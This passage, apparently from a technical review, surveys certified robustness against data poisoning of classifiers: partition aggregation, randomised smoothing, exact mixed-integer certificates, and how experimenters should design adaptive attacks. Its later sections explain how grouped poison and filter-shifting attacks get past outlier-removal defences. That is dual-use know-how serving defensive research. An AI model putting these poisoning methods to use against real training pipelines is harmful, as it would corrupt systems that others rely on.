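Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate scales the same way. If each model trains on n examples and the leading class is ahead by a fraction g of the votes, the certified budget is about gN/(2n). In the example with 50 models, g is 0.48 and n is 1,000, so the budget is again 12. So if the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for its successor, Finite Aggregation, using Finite Aggregation's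 own certificate.

They tested the idea by making the individual models learn from less data. They used data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, to match the original accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third on German traffic signs. They increased the number of parts accordingly. The certified budget roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

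This is a useful way to improve a defence, but it is weak evidence for the conjecture. With twice as many models and the same vote shares, the gap in votes is twice as large, so Deep Partition Aggregation's own formula already predicts the doubling. The conjecture's distinctive claim is that no other defence could do much better, and these experiments, which included no attacks, did not test that.

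A second experiment comes closer to testing the conjecture. In an earlier evaluation, defences based on nearest neighbours, which classify an image by comparing it with similar training images, had tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when the required accuracy was low. If the conjecture is right, those defences must contain a more efficient learner. Wang and colleagues extracted one, used it inside Deep Partition Aggregation, and got robustness similar to that of the nearest-neighbour defences. But failing to find such a learner would not have refuted the conjecture, since one might still exist.

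### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing limits the influence of each example by adding noise. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, treats training and prediction together as one function of the training data. The defender adds random noise to the training data, trains a model and records its prediction, then repeats this many times and counts the predictions as votes. A small change by the attacker only slightly changes the distribution of noisy training sets, so the vote shares can't change much either. The certified budget increases with the winning prediction's lead.

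The guarantee is that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. Like Rose and Oprea's certificates, it is usually probabilistic, but for attacks that only change labels, Rosenfeld avoids sampling models. He fixes the features in advance and fits a linear model by least squares, so the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the labels. He can then calculate a bound on how often random label changes would push that sum past the point where the prediction changes.

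On MNIST's 1s and 7s, Rosenfeld certified 75% accuracy with 4% of the labels changed, a level at which an undefended network does worse than random guessing. Levine and Feizi later certified 95.5% accuracy on the same digits with 5,952 of 13,007 labels changed, or about 46%. The certified budget rose because the defence and proof were different, not because the attacker's task on this data had become harder.

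#### A worked example with bagging

The noise can also be a random choice of training examples. In bagging, each model trains on a "bag" of b examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N available. If an attacker has replaced m examples, the chance that a bag contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^b.$$

Bags that contain no poisoned examples produce the same models as before the poisoning. Poisoning can therefore lower the leading class's vote share by at most the probability that a bag contains a poisoned example, and raise the runner-up's share by at most the same amount. The prediction cannot change if the leader is ahead by more than twice this probability. Jia, Cao and Gong proved this certificate, and Rose and Oprea later derived it as a special case of a more general framework.

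As before, there are 50,000 training images, each model trains on 1,000 of them, and the top two classes receive 68% and 20% of the votes. With 13 replacements, 22.9% of bags contain at least one replaced image, which can reduce the 48-point lead by at most twice that, or 45.8 points. With 14 replacements the lead could shrink by 48.8 points, so the certified budget is 13. Deep Partition Aggregation certifies only six replacements with the same vote shares, because each replacement can affect two of its 50 models.

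Deep Partition Aggregation consists of 50 models and counts all their votes, so its vote counts are exact. Bagging's certificate uses the vote shares over all possible bags, and 1,000 models give only an estimate of them. Rose and Oprea divide their 0.001 chance of error on CIFAR-10 among 10,000 test images and ten classes, leaving one chance in 100 million for each estimate. At that error rate, if 680 of 1,000 models vote for the leader and 200 for the runner-up, the lower bound on the leader's share is about 59% and the upper bound on the runner-up's is about 28%. Using these bounds instead of the observed shares reduces the certified budget from 13 to 8. With 10,000 models and the same vote shares, it would be 12.

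#### The f-divergence framework

Rose and Oprea combine their limits on the attacker by using f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. For distributions μ and ν over a list of possible outcomes x, the f-divergence is

$$\sum_x \nu(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}\right).$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and an integral replaces the sum when the noise is continuous. Choosing f(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance. To compute a certificate, Rose and Oprea first bound how far any permitted attack can move the distribution of noisy training sets. They then find the worst vote shares that bound allows and check whether the leader still wins.

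Deep Partition Aggregation fits this scheme if we imagine picking one of its 50 models at random. An attack that reaches r of them moves the distribution by at most r/50, and a lead of 0.48 again tolerates 12. Saxena and colleagues (2026) extended the defence to backdoors by adding noise to the test image as well, and Rose and Oprea rederive their bound. If the trigger moves the distribution of noisy test images by at most t, the total becomes

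$$\frac{r}{50} + \left(1 - \frac{r}{50}\right)t.$$

With t = 0.1 and the same lead, the budget falls from 12 models to 7. For Gaussian noise, t is about 0.1 when the trigger moves the image by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

A limit on how far the attacker may move each training image can raise the certified budget if it is small compared with the noise. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose a bag contains one poisoned image that the attacker has moved by a distance of 1, the equivalent of turning one black pixel white. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned versions of that bag is 0.68, whereas bagging alone would have to assume the maximum of 1. If the image is moved by a distance of 2, the total variation distance is 0.95. This fits their results, in which the certified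 budget was much larger with a limit of 1 than with unlimited changes, but only slightly larger with a limit of 2.

#### What "tight" means for these certificates

Rose and Oprea show that the bagging certificate is tight if the records are all distinct, meaning that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger budget, because some learner with those shares would fail beyond it. That learner switches its vote whenever its bag contains a replaced image. An ordinary network trained on 1,000 images may tolerate many more than one, so a tight certificate can still be far below the true breakdown budget of the system in the experiment. Rose and Oprea acknowledge that their method uses no information about the particular data set or learner, and suggest that using it might give stronger certificates.

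Noise in the images or labels can introduce a second kind of slack. To keep the calculation manageable, Rose and Oprea bound the difference between the clean and poisoned versions of each bag and then average over bags. The average is exact when the drawn examples can be identified from the data, as in pure bagging with distinct records. With added noise, different bags can produce the same data, so the true difference between the distributions may be smaller than the average. The certificates of an earlier defence, BagFlip, have the same property. Rose and Oprea reproduce them exactly and point out that BagFlip's models, which are trained without information about which examples were drawn, may be more robust than their certificates indicate.

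Rose and Oprea's largest gains came on MNIST's 1s and 7s. In the backdoor experiment, the attacker could move each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of up to 1. An earlier method, RAB, which adds noise to the full training set, certified almost nothing once the attacker poisoned more than 0.5% of the images. Rose and Oprea still certified over 45% of the test images with 2% of the training set poisoned, or about 260 images. RAB trains every model on all 260 poisoned images, whereas a bag of 100 training images contains two of them on average. When the attacker could alter both images and labels, Rose and Oprea's certificates for these digits extended to 3.5% of the training set. Adding noise to the labels helped only on the data sets with two classes.

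A classifier that always answered "1" would be correct on about half of these test images, however much of the training data was poisoned. The 45% accuracy that the certificate guarantees at 2% poison is therefore lower than this classifier's accuracy.

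## Finding the exact threshold on small problems

When a certificate and an attack leave a wide undecided range between them, the certificate may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both. On a small enough problem, we can compute the true breakdown budget and compare each with it.

Suppose a classifier has 100 training points, each labelled A or B, and gives a new input the majority label among its five nearest training points. All five neighbours of the test input are labelled A. The attacker may only change labels, and the classifier fails if its prediction for the test input becomes B. The attacker needs to change three of the five labels to make B the majority, so the true breakdown budget is 3.

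If an experimenter ignores the neighbours and changes labels in random order, the prediction changes when they reach the third of the five neighbours. On average the five neighbours are evenly spread through the order, so the third comes at position 3 × 101/6, or 50.5. The experimenter would therefore estimate the breakdown at about 50% of the data, when the true threshold is 3%, and overstate the robustness about seventeenfold. Repeatedly trying three random labels at a time would hardly help, because only one set of three in 16,170 consists entirely of neighbours.

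An exhaustive search answers the question without any insight into the classifier. There are 100 ways to change one label and 4,950 ways to change two, and trying all 5,050 shows that none of them changes the prediction. If a proof had certified a budget of 1, it would cover half of the two changes that the prediction withstands. With only the proof and the random attack, we would know that the threshold lay between 2 and about 50.

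Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as problems grow. For example, there are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 labels out of 1,000. Exact methods for larger problems have to use the structure of the model or its training.

### Networks in which every label has a fixed influence

The nearest-neighbour case is easy because changing one label doesn't alter the influence of the others. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) finds the same property in some neural networks. It studies infinitely wide networks, a mathematical limit in which training can be described exactly using the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. For a suitable loss, the trained network predicts by a weighted vote of the training labels.

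The weights in this vote normally depend on all the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that with strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits individual examples, training gives every example the same weight whatever the labels are. Each example's influence on a test input then depends only on the kernel. If example i contributes $a_i$ to the current prediction and the contributions add up to S, changing its label lowers the total by $2a_i$. The prediction changes once the attacker has changed labels with

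$$\sum_{i \in F} a_i > \frac{S}{2},$$

where F is the set of changed labels. The cheapest attack starts with the largest contribution and works down. With contributions of 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2, the total is 12. Changing the first label leaves 2 and changing the second as well leaves −6, so the true breakdown budget is 2. Our nearest-neighbour vote is the case in which five contributions equal 1 and the rest equal 0.

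Sorting the contributions is fast even for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. A similar argument gives the exact threshold for a single network with more than two classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against as many as 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set.

They also used the method to measure how loose Levine and Feizi's voting certificate is. That certificate assumes that one changed label can flip a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many changed labels it takes to flip each model's vote, then find the combination of flipped votes that changes the outcome with the fewest changed labels. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and three models all vote for A. Flipping their votes takes 10, 25 and 40 changed labels. B needs two votes to win, so an attacker must change at least 35 labels. The prediction therefore survives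 34 changed labels, while Levine and Feizi's formula certifies only 1.

The gap was also large on real images. With ten models on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images withstood at least 219 changed labels. Levine and Feizi's formula can't certify more than 5 with ten models, so it understates the threshold for these images more than fortyfold. With 12 models on MNIST, half withstood at least 356 changed labels, and the formula can certify at most 6. All these models minimised squared error with strong regularisation. For ensembles with more than two classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the threshold instead of a single number, but the two are nearly equal.

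As the number of models grows, each one trains on less data, until changing one label can flip a model's vote and the two certificates agree. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the median budget was 173. An engineer relying on the voting formula would have chosen 1,000 models over ten, although the ten withstand more changed labels. On MNIST's 1s and 7s, a single model trained on all the data kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's certified accuracy had fallen to zero.

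### Graph networks in which the weights change

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, had already addressed the harder case, in which changing a label also changes the weights of the other examples. They study graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. One of their data sets consists of scientific papers linked by citations.

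The attacker's problem can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record which labels the attacker changes, and further constraints restrict the weights to those that training on the changed labels would produce. A solver then looks for the labels that push the prediction furthest towards the other class. If even those labels don't change the predicted class, no attack within the budget can succeed. The reformulation involves no approximation, so the answer is exact for an infinitely wide network.

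The program uses three yes-or-no variables for each labelled item, which suits graph data because few items have labels. In Cora-MLb, a two-class set of 1,245 papers, only 20 papers have labels in training, so an attacker limited to 5% of the labels can change just one. With one label changed, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust graph network, 52.8% for another graph network, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignored the citations. No prediction withstood four changed labels.

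However, the attacker may need a different set of four labels for each prediction. Sabanayagam and colleagues also solved the problem for an attacker who must choose one set of label changes to alter as many of 50 predictions as possible. For a standard graph convolutional network, 43.6% of the predictions stayed the same under the worst set of four changes and under the worst set of five, and 41.6% did under the worst set of six. The true breakdown budget is therefore at most 4 if failure means changing one chosen prediction, but on average more than 6 if it means changing 60% of them. They found similar plateaus on several data sets and don't know what causes them.

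Exact answers also show when a certificate that takes less computation is good enough. Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the exact certificate with a relaxed version on Citeseer, another citation graph, with six classes and 120 labelled papers. For one network, the certified accuracy with one changed label was 35.3% by the exact method and 34.7% by the relaxed one. With two changed labels, it was 9.3% and 8.7%. All the other results were identical. The certified accuracy is low here because the models are fragile, not because the proof is loose. One changed label took the graph convolutional network from 66% to 10.7%.

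Certifying one prediction on the two-class graphs took seconds to minutes. Certifying 50 predictions together took 4.2 hours on average, and up to three days in rare cases. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit of this approach at a few hundred training points.

### Encoding an entire training run

No real network is infinitely wide, and neither of these methods lets the attacker alter the inputs. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions by writing the attack, the training and the test as one optimisation problem.

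- **Data changes.** Each training example has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the attacker has modified it, and these variables can add up to no more than the budget. Other variables hold the modified features and label, within the limits of the threat model.
- **Training.** For every step, constraints compute the model's outputs, the gradients and the new parameters. The parameters depend on the attack, so they are variables too, and the constraints have to multiply variables together. This makes the program quadratic and much harder to solve than a linear one.
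- **Test.** A yes-or-no variable for each test example records the predicted class, and the solver maximises the number of errors.

The starting parameters and the order of the examples are fixed, so each result applies to one random seed.

Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, so the worst possible damage is at least as large as the damage that attack causes. The solver also relaxes the problem, for instance by letting yes-or-no variables take fractional values, and the relaxed optimum gives an upper bound on the damage. When the two bounds are equal, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, both bounds are still valid.

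Suppose the solver stops after finding an attack within the poisoning budget that causes 9 errors on 40 test examples and proving that no attack within that budget causes more than 15. The budget is enough to break the model if failure means at least 8 errors, and the model is certified robust at that budget if failure means at least 16. If failure means at least 12, we can't tell. To find the true breakdown budget, an experimenter would raise the budget one poisoned example at a time until the worst-case attack met the failure criterion.

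Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on 80 iris flowers, 100 points from a synthetic data set called Halfmoons, and 320 diabetes patients. Every model had a single linear layer, and the solver ran for up to an hour on each problem. On Halfmoons, it proved its attack was the best possible only for budgets of up to five changed labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion to choose six, so the exact method got little further than a fast exhaustive search might have. For larger budgets, it still produced valid certificates.

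In the iris experiment, tightening the relaxation lowered the upper limit on damage faster but had little effect on the attacks the solver found. An added local search, which swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retrains, found strong attacks quickly. A wide undecided range can therefore require both a tighter relaxation and a local search.

### Interval bounds for gradient training

Bounding the parameters during training takes less computation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter and updates both at each step, so that every model the attacker could produce lies between them. If no model within the limits meets the failure criterion, no permitted attack can succeed. The method applies to ordinary neural networks and does not require voting or infinite width.

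The limits can become very loose. For example, let a model have one parameter θ and loss ½(θ − 1)², so the gradient is θ − 1, and let each step subtract a tenth of the gradient. Suppose earlier poisoning could have left θ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. One clean step shrinks the true range to 0.91–1.09. The interval method bounds the parameter and the gradient separately, so it includes the impossible combination of θ = 1.1 and a gradient of −0.1 (the gradient at 1.1 is +0.1), and its range grows to 0.89–1.11. After 16 steps, the number in the iris experiment, the interval is about 25 times as wide as the true range.

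The method also applies the full budget to every batch, the small group of examples used in one training step. The iris experiment had a budget of eight examples and split its 80 examples into four batches per pass. Interval bounds would have to allow for eight poisoned examples in each batch, or 32 in total, even though the attacker controls only eight.

Sosnin and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind certified a test accuracy of 0% in all their experiments. They attribute this to their data sets being smaller than those in earlier work. A handful of poisoned examples is a large share of 80 or 100 examples. A certificate of 0% doesn't show that the models were fragile. Sosnin and colleagues' own program starts from limits at least as tight as the interval ones, so its certificates are never worse, even when the solver runs out of time.

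Mohgaonkar and colleagues also say that interval bounds become uninformative within a few training steps, especially with many classes. Their own certificate did much better on CIFAR-10, but it is exact only for an infinitely wide network, whereas interval bounds hold for the network actually trained.

### Linear classifiers with thousands of examples

Gupta and colleagues prove that their label-changing problem is NP-complete by turning a known hard problem into it. Given a network of nodes and links, they build a training set in which the minimum number of labels the attacker must change equals the minimum number of nodes that together touch every link. A fast method for the label-changing problem would therefore also solve the network problem. The proof concerns the worst case, and particular data sets may be much easier.

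For the lower bound, Gupta and colleagues split the training set into parts, use a mixed-integer solver to find the fewest changes needed for each part, and add up the results. The total can't exceed the true minimum for the full set, because any attack on the full set is also an attack on each part. But it can be far below that minimum, because each part may use a different classifier.

For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the attacker's label and train a classifier on the enlarged set. They then count the original labels that this classifier gets wrong. Changing exactly those labels gives a data set that the classifier fits perfectly, as their definition of success requires. Computing each bound took less than four minutes per test point on average.

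The average upper bound is about 29 times the average lower bound for the census records and 56 times for the letters. For photographs of pullovers and shirts, the lower bound averages 0.01 changed labels and the upper bound 1,390. The lower bound is probably so low because each photograph has 784 pixels. Splitting the 10,800 photographs into 20 parts would leave only 540 in each, and a linear classifier with that many weights can usually fit any labels on a few hundred images, so small parts add nothing to the total.

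Averages also hide large differences between test points. The lower bound was zero for most of the census records but above 500 for 5% of them. For one handwritten 0, the upper bound was two changed labels, so there was almost no undecided range even without a useful lower bound.

Gupta and colleagues compared their upper bound with IP-Relabel, an earlier attack that uses knowledge of the model and its loss. IP-Relabel found a set of labels to change for only 19% of the census test points, while their method found one for all of them. Someone who relied on IP-Relabel might have taken its failures on the other 81% as evidence of robustness.

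### Removing records from a regression

Statisticians similarly ask how few records someone would have to remove from a published study's data to reverse its conclusion. Here the threat model allows only deletions, and failure might mean that an estimated effect changes sign or loses statistical significance.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, estimate how few records must be removed to reverse a conclusion. They rank the records by influence, which is roughly the effect of giving a record slightly less weight, and add up the estimated effects until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same idea to gene-expression data and notes that the approximation works best when the removed share is small.

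Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of a sample can often reverse both the sign and the significance of an estimated effect. This can happen even when the estimate looks very precise, and without gross outliers or a badly chosen model. One of their examples is the Oregon Medicaid experiment, a randomised trial of public health insurance.

In a sample of 100,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1, the standard error is about 0.003, so the mean is more than six standard errors above zero. Yet removing the largest 0.7% of the values makes it negative. Removing the largest values always lowers a mean the most, so this threshold is exact for the sample. With a million values, the standard error would be about a third as large, but the share to remove would still be about 0.7%.

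In a regression with several variables, removing one record can change the influence of the others, so the ranking may miss the smallest set that reverses the conclusion. If rerunning the regression without the selected records reverses the conclusion, the number of records removed is an upper bound on the true breakdown budget. If the ranking finds no small set, one may still exist, so the audit, like an attack, can't certify that a conclusion is safe.

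### Using small exact results to judge larger tests

The ratios from small problems don't transfer to large ones. In the nearest-neighbour example, the random attack overstated robustness seventeenfold with 100 training points. With 1,000 points and the same five neighbours, the true breakdown budget would still be 3, but the random attack would need about 500 changes on average and overstate robustness 167-fold.

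Exact results for infinitely wide networks don't transfer directly either. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a bound on the difference between such a network and one of width w that shrinks in proportion to ln(w)/√w. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the bound only about sixfold. They note that its constants are unknown, so we can't calculate how wide a network must be to guarantee that its predictions match those of the infinite one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also rely on image features that another network learned without labels. An attacker who could alter the images might corrupt those features, and the certificate would then no longer apply.

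Small problems are still useful for testing certificates and attack methods. The experimenter can check a certificate by searching every permitted attack for one that contradicts it. If an attack method needs far more poison than the known optimum on a small problem, its failure against a large model is poor evidence that the model is robust. A method that finds the optimum on a small problem may still miss it on a large model, where it has many more ways to get stuck.

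Knowing why a bound is loose can be more useful than knowing how loose it is. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' results suggest that voting certificates are loosest when each model has plenty of data. An experimenter can check this on a large ensemble by attacking one of its models. If changing a single label flips that model's vote, the certificate's assumption is realistic for that model. If strong attacks have to change hundreds of labels, the certificate is probably loose, though only a proof could raise the certified budget.

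## Choosing attacks that test the bound

On a model too large for exact methods, an experimenter has to estimate the breakdown budget by running attacks. When an attack fails, either the defence withstood it or the attack was poor. We can make a poor attack a less likely explanation by requiring five things:

- The attack uses all the freedom that the theorem's threat model gives, and no more. If a bound allows new examples with any content, an attack that only relabels old ones hardly tests it.
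- It is an *adaptive attack*, meaning that its designer knew the defence and aimed at it.
- It succeeds when the experimenter switches off the defence and changes nothing else.
- The experimenter retunes it at each poisoning budget, since the best way to use 30% poison may differ from the best way to use 3%.
- It gets comparable computing effort at each budget and against each defence. Otherwise a defence can look robust just because attacking it is slow.

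### A bound that comes with its own attack

Steinhardt and colleagues derive their attack from the same calculation as their bound, so it fully accounts for the defence. Their defender discards outliers and then trains a support vector machine (SVM), a type of linear classifier, on the remaining points. The defender identifies outliers with two filters, both based on the centroid, or average, of each class. The sphere filter discards points too far from their class's centroid in any direction, while the slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids. The points that pass both filters form the feasible set F, and a sensible attacker adds only points from F.

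The SVM uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples well inside the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as examples move towards the wrong side. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never lower than the error rate, and an upper bound on the loss is also an upper bound on the error.

The quantity of interest is the highest test loss that any poison could cause. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with something they can compute, in three steps:

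1. They use the loss on the clean training data in place of the test loss. This assumes that the training set is large enough, and the model restrained enough, for the two to be close.
2. They add the loss on the poisoned points. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total and needs no assumption.
3. They let the defender train on all the clean data, although the filter would remove some of it. This assumes that the filter removes little that matters.

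The result is the minimax loss,

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p),$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison, and L adds up the losses of a model with parameters θ. The attacker chooses the poison first and the defender then finds the best model for the mixture. For any model θ at all, M is at most

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

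where ε is the poison as a share of the clean data and ℓ is the loss on one example. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data, and the worst feasible point has a loss of 0.2. With 30% poison, U is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. If the defender settled for this model, no attack could push the total above 0.09. The defender actually picks the model with the lowest total, so the outcome can't be any worse.

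The search for a model with a low U also produces the attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the feasible point with the highest loss, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and that point. These points form the candidate attack. The loss after training on them is a lower bound on M, and the lowest U found is an upper bound. For a convex loss and a filter that the poison can't influence, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows. If the bounds are close and the attack has done little harm, no other attack could do much better by this measure.

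| Data | Centroids in the filter | Poison, as a share of clean data | Error without poison | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s | True | 30% | 1% | 4% or less |
| Dogs and fish | True | 30% | 1% | 4% or less |
| IMDB film reviews | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST 1s and 7s | Estimated from mixed data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | Estimated from mixed data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

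On the two image data sets, when the filter used the true centroids, the attack's loss matched the upper bound, and both were below 0.1. Steinhardt and colleagues also tried two simpler attacks. One added clean points with the wrong label and was too weak, and the other followed the gradient of the test loss and seemed to get stuck. The failure of these two attacks alone would not have been good evidence that the filter was robust on these images, even though it was.

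The match was much worse for text. The features of a film review are word counts, which must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped this restriction when they computed the ceiling, so the ceiling also covers impossible reviews. They had to restore it for the attack, and on IMDB they did this by rounding the counts, which may weaken the attack. This left a wide gap between the ceiling and what the attack achieved on both IMDB and the Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails. The IMDB attack still almost doubled the error. IMDB has 89,527 distinct words and only 25,000 training reviews, and many of the words have nothing to do with whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker a lot of freedom to construct poisoned reviews that pass the filter.

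M also differs from the harm we care about because it includes the loss on the poison. If the model ignores the poison, M can be high while predictions on clean data barely change. On the image data sets, the model fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small budgets, so this made little difference.

### When the poison moves the filter

A filter that estimates the centroids from the mixed data lets the attacker move the boundary that is supposed to stop them.

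Consider a filter in one dimension that keeps points within a distance r of a class's estimated centre. The clean points average 0, and the attacker places poison equal to a fraction e of them at position x. The estimated centre moves to ex/(1 + e), so the poison passes if

$$x - \frac{ex}{1+e} \le r, \quad\text{or}\quad x \le (1+e)\,r.$$

With 3% poison, the attacker can place points 3% further out than a fixed filter would allow, and with 30% poison they can place them 30% further out. A larger budget therefore gives the attacker more points and increases the effect each point can have.

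The slab filter has a further weakness, because moving one centroid also rotates the line between the two centroids. In the 30% attack on MNIST, Steinhardt and colleagues placed almost all the poison at one location, which rotated the slab so far that the poison could lie well beyond the other class's centroid and still pass the filter.

A filter that depends on the poison also invalidates the proof that the floor and ceiling meet. The proof requires the average of two permitted attacks to be permitted too, which may not hold here. Steinhardt and colleagues still computed useful bounds for small budgets, although part of their search for the worst poison relied on random sampling. On MNIST with up to 5% poison, they found a maximum training loss of 0.12, which corresponds to an error of at most 12%. If failure means an error above 15%, the certified budget is at least 5% and the empirical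 breakdown point is at most 30%.

### Attacks that pass five filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested a wider range of filters, all fitted to the mixed data. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three discarded, respectively, points that a model trained on all the data fits badly (the loss filter), points outside the data's main directions of variation, and points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. They ran the filters one at a time and scored each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most, since a real attacker might not know which filter to expect.

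Koh and colleagues' attacks place poisoned points in tight groups. An isolated strange point looks suspicious, but a tight group of strange points does not, because each has close neighbours. A model is also more likely to fit a group than a single point, which helps the group pass the loss filter. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping need not make the attack less effective. For SVMs and logistic regression with two classes, suppose the filter is fixed and the region it accepts for each class is convex. Then an attacker who can produce certain parameters with some set of poisoned points can produce the same parameters with copies of just two points, one per class, using no more poison in total.

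Grouping doesn't fool the sphere and slab filters, because 3% poison hardly moves a centroid. The attacks therefore search only among points that these filters accept. Koh and colleagues developed three versions:

- The influence attack repeatedly adjusts the poison to increase the test loss.
- The KKT attack starts from harmful "decoy" parameters and looks for poison that would make training settle near them, much like the target parameters behind a reachability threshold.
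- The min-max attack is an improved version of the 2017 attack. It accepts only poison that the decoy parameters fit well, so that the model doesn't simply ignore it.

The table gives results with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, which is about 124 emails for Enron. Without poison, the error is 3% on Enron and 12% on IMDB.

| Attack | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
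|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST's 1s and 7s with up to 3% poison. This failure is informative because the same attack had worked on Enron, and the bounds from 2017 already implied that little damage was possible on MNIST at small budgets.

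Given these times, an experimenter who ran each attack for an hour would have seen the KKT and min-max attacks exceed 17%, but not the influence attack. A fixed time limit can also distort comparisons between poisoning budgets. Older gradient attacks optimise every poisoned point separately, so on Enron they have 41 points to optimise at 1% and 124 at 3%. The larger attack therefore gets less computation per point, and the damage may seem to level off even though a better-optimised attack could do more. Using only two distinct points avoids this problem.

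The best strategy can also change with the budget. At 3% poison on Enron, tracking how the poison moved the filters added only a few points to the error caused by the influence attack. At 30% on MNIST, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 points without tracking and 7.5 points with it. The 2017 attack, which Steinhardt and colleagues designed to move the filter, raised it by 39 points. Koh and colleagues suggest that their influence attack may have been badly tuned for this budget or that its method may not suit large budgets. Anyone who reused it at 30% without trying other attacks would have thought the filters were far safer than they were.

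### What the earlier attacks would have shown

Koh and colleagues compared their attacks on Enron with older ones, including improved versions of two of them. They modified the standard gradient attack so that its poison would pass the sphere and slab filters, but it never pushed the error beyond 10%. They also gave the 2017 min-max attack a better way of producing whole-number word counts, but it reached only 10.0% error against the loss filter. Adding examples with the wrong label was much less effective than the new attacks.

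Suppose failure means an error above 12%. An experimenter using only the older attacks would have found no breakdown with up to 3% poison, but the influence attack raised the error to 13% with 1% poison. The experimenter would therefore have overestimated the breakdown budget by more than a factor of three. They would have had no hint of this from the results, because the older attacks did some damage, which then appeared to stop growing.

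The experimenter would probably also have drawn the wrong conclusion about the filters. The loss filter defeated the 2017 attack, so it would have looked like the one to deploy. But that attack was adapted only to the sphere and slab filters. When Koh and colleagues designed the attack to account for the loss filter too, the error on Enron rose to 23.7%. They found that the sphere filter was essential, the slab and loss filters each reduced the damage by a few points, and the other two contributed almost nothing.

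The 2017 bound on Enron was far above what the attacks of the time achieved. Later attacks suggest that this gap arose partly because the earlier attacks were weak, rather than entirely because the bound was loose.

The loss filter did better when the attacker was wrong about the defender's model. Koh and colleagues prepared attacks for one training method and used them against another, for instance by switching from the hinge loss to the logistic loss. The attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. This result is somewhat reassuring for a defender whose training method is secret, but it is not evidence about a bound that assumes the attacker knows everything.

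### Checking the attack without the defence

A published success rate is a poor substitute for running the attack on the undefended system. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran four attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, two targeting single images and two using backdoors. In setups close to those of the original papers, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. These rates are averages over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and starting models, whereas some earlier experiments had used a single starting model or a single target image.

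Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. When the victim's training included data augmentation, the success rates of the two targeted attacks fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision and from 88% to 19% for convex polytope. The success rate of one of the backdoors fell from 69% to as low as 18% on ResNet-18, which is more widely used than the network in the original tests. Limiting the change to any pixel to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 also weakened all four attacks.

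Augmentation was not meant as a defence, but it alone cuts the success rate of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Suppose an experimenter adds an outlier filter to a training process that already uses augmentation, and the attack then succeeds 15% of the time. The filter seems to have stopped most of the attacks if the result is compared with the 88% baseline, but it lowered the success rate by only four percentage points. The undefended comparison therefore has to use the same network, data, optimiser and augmentation as the defended one.

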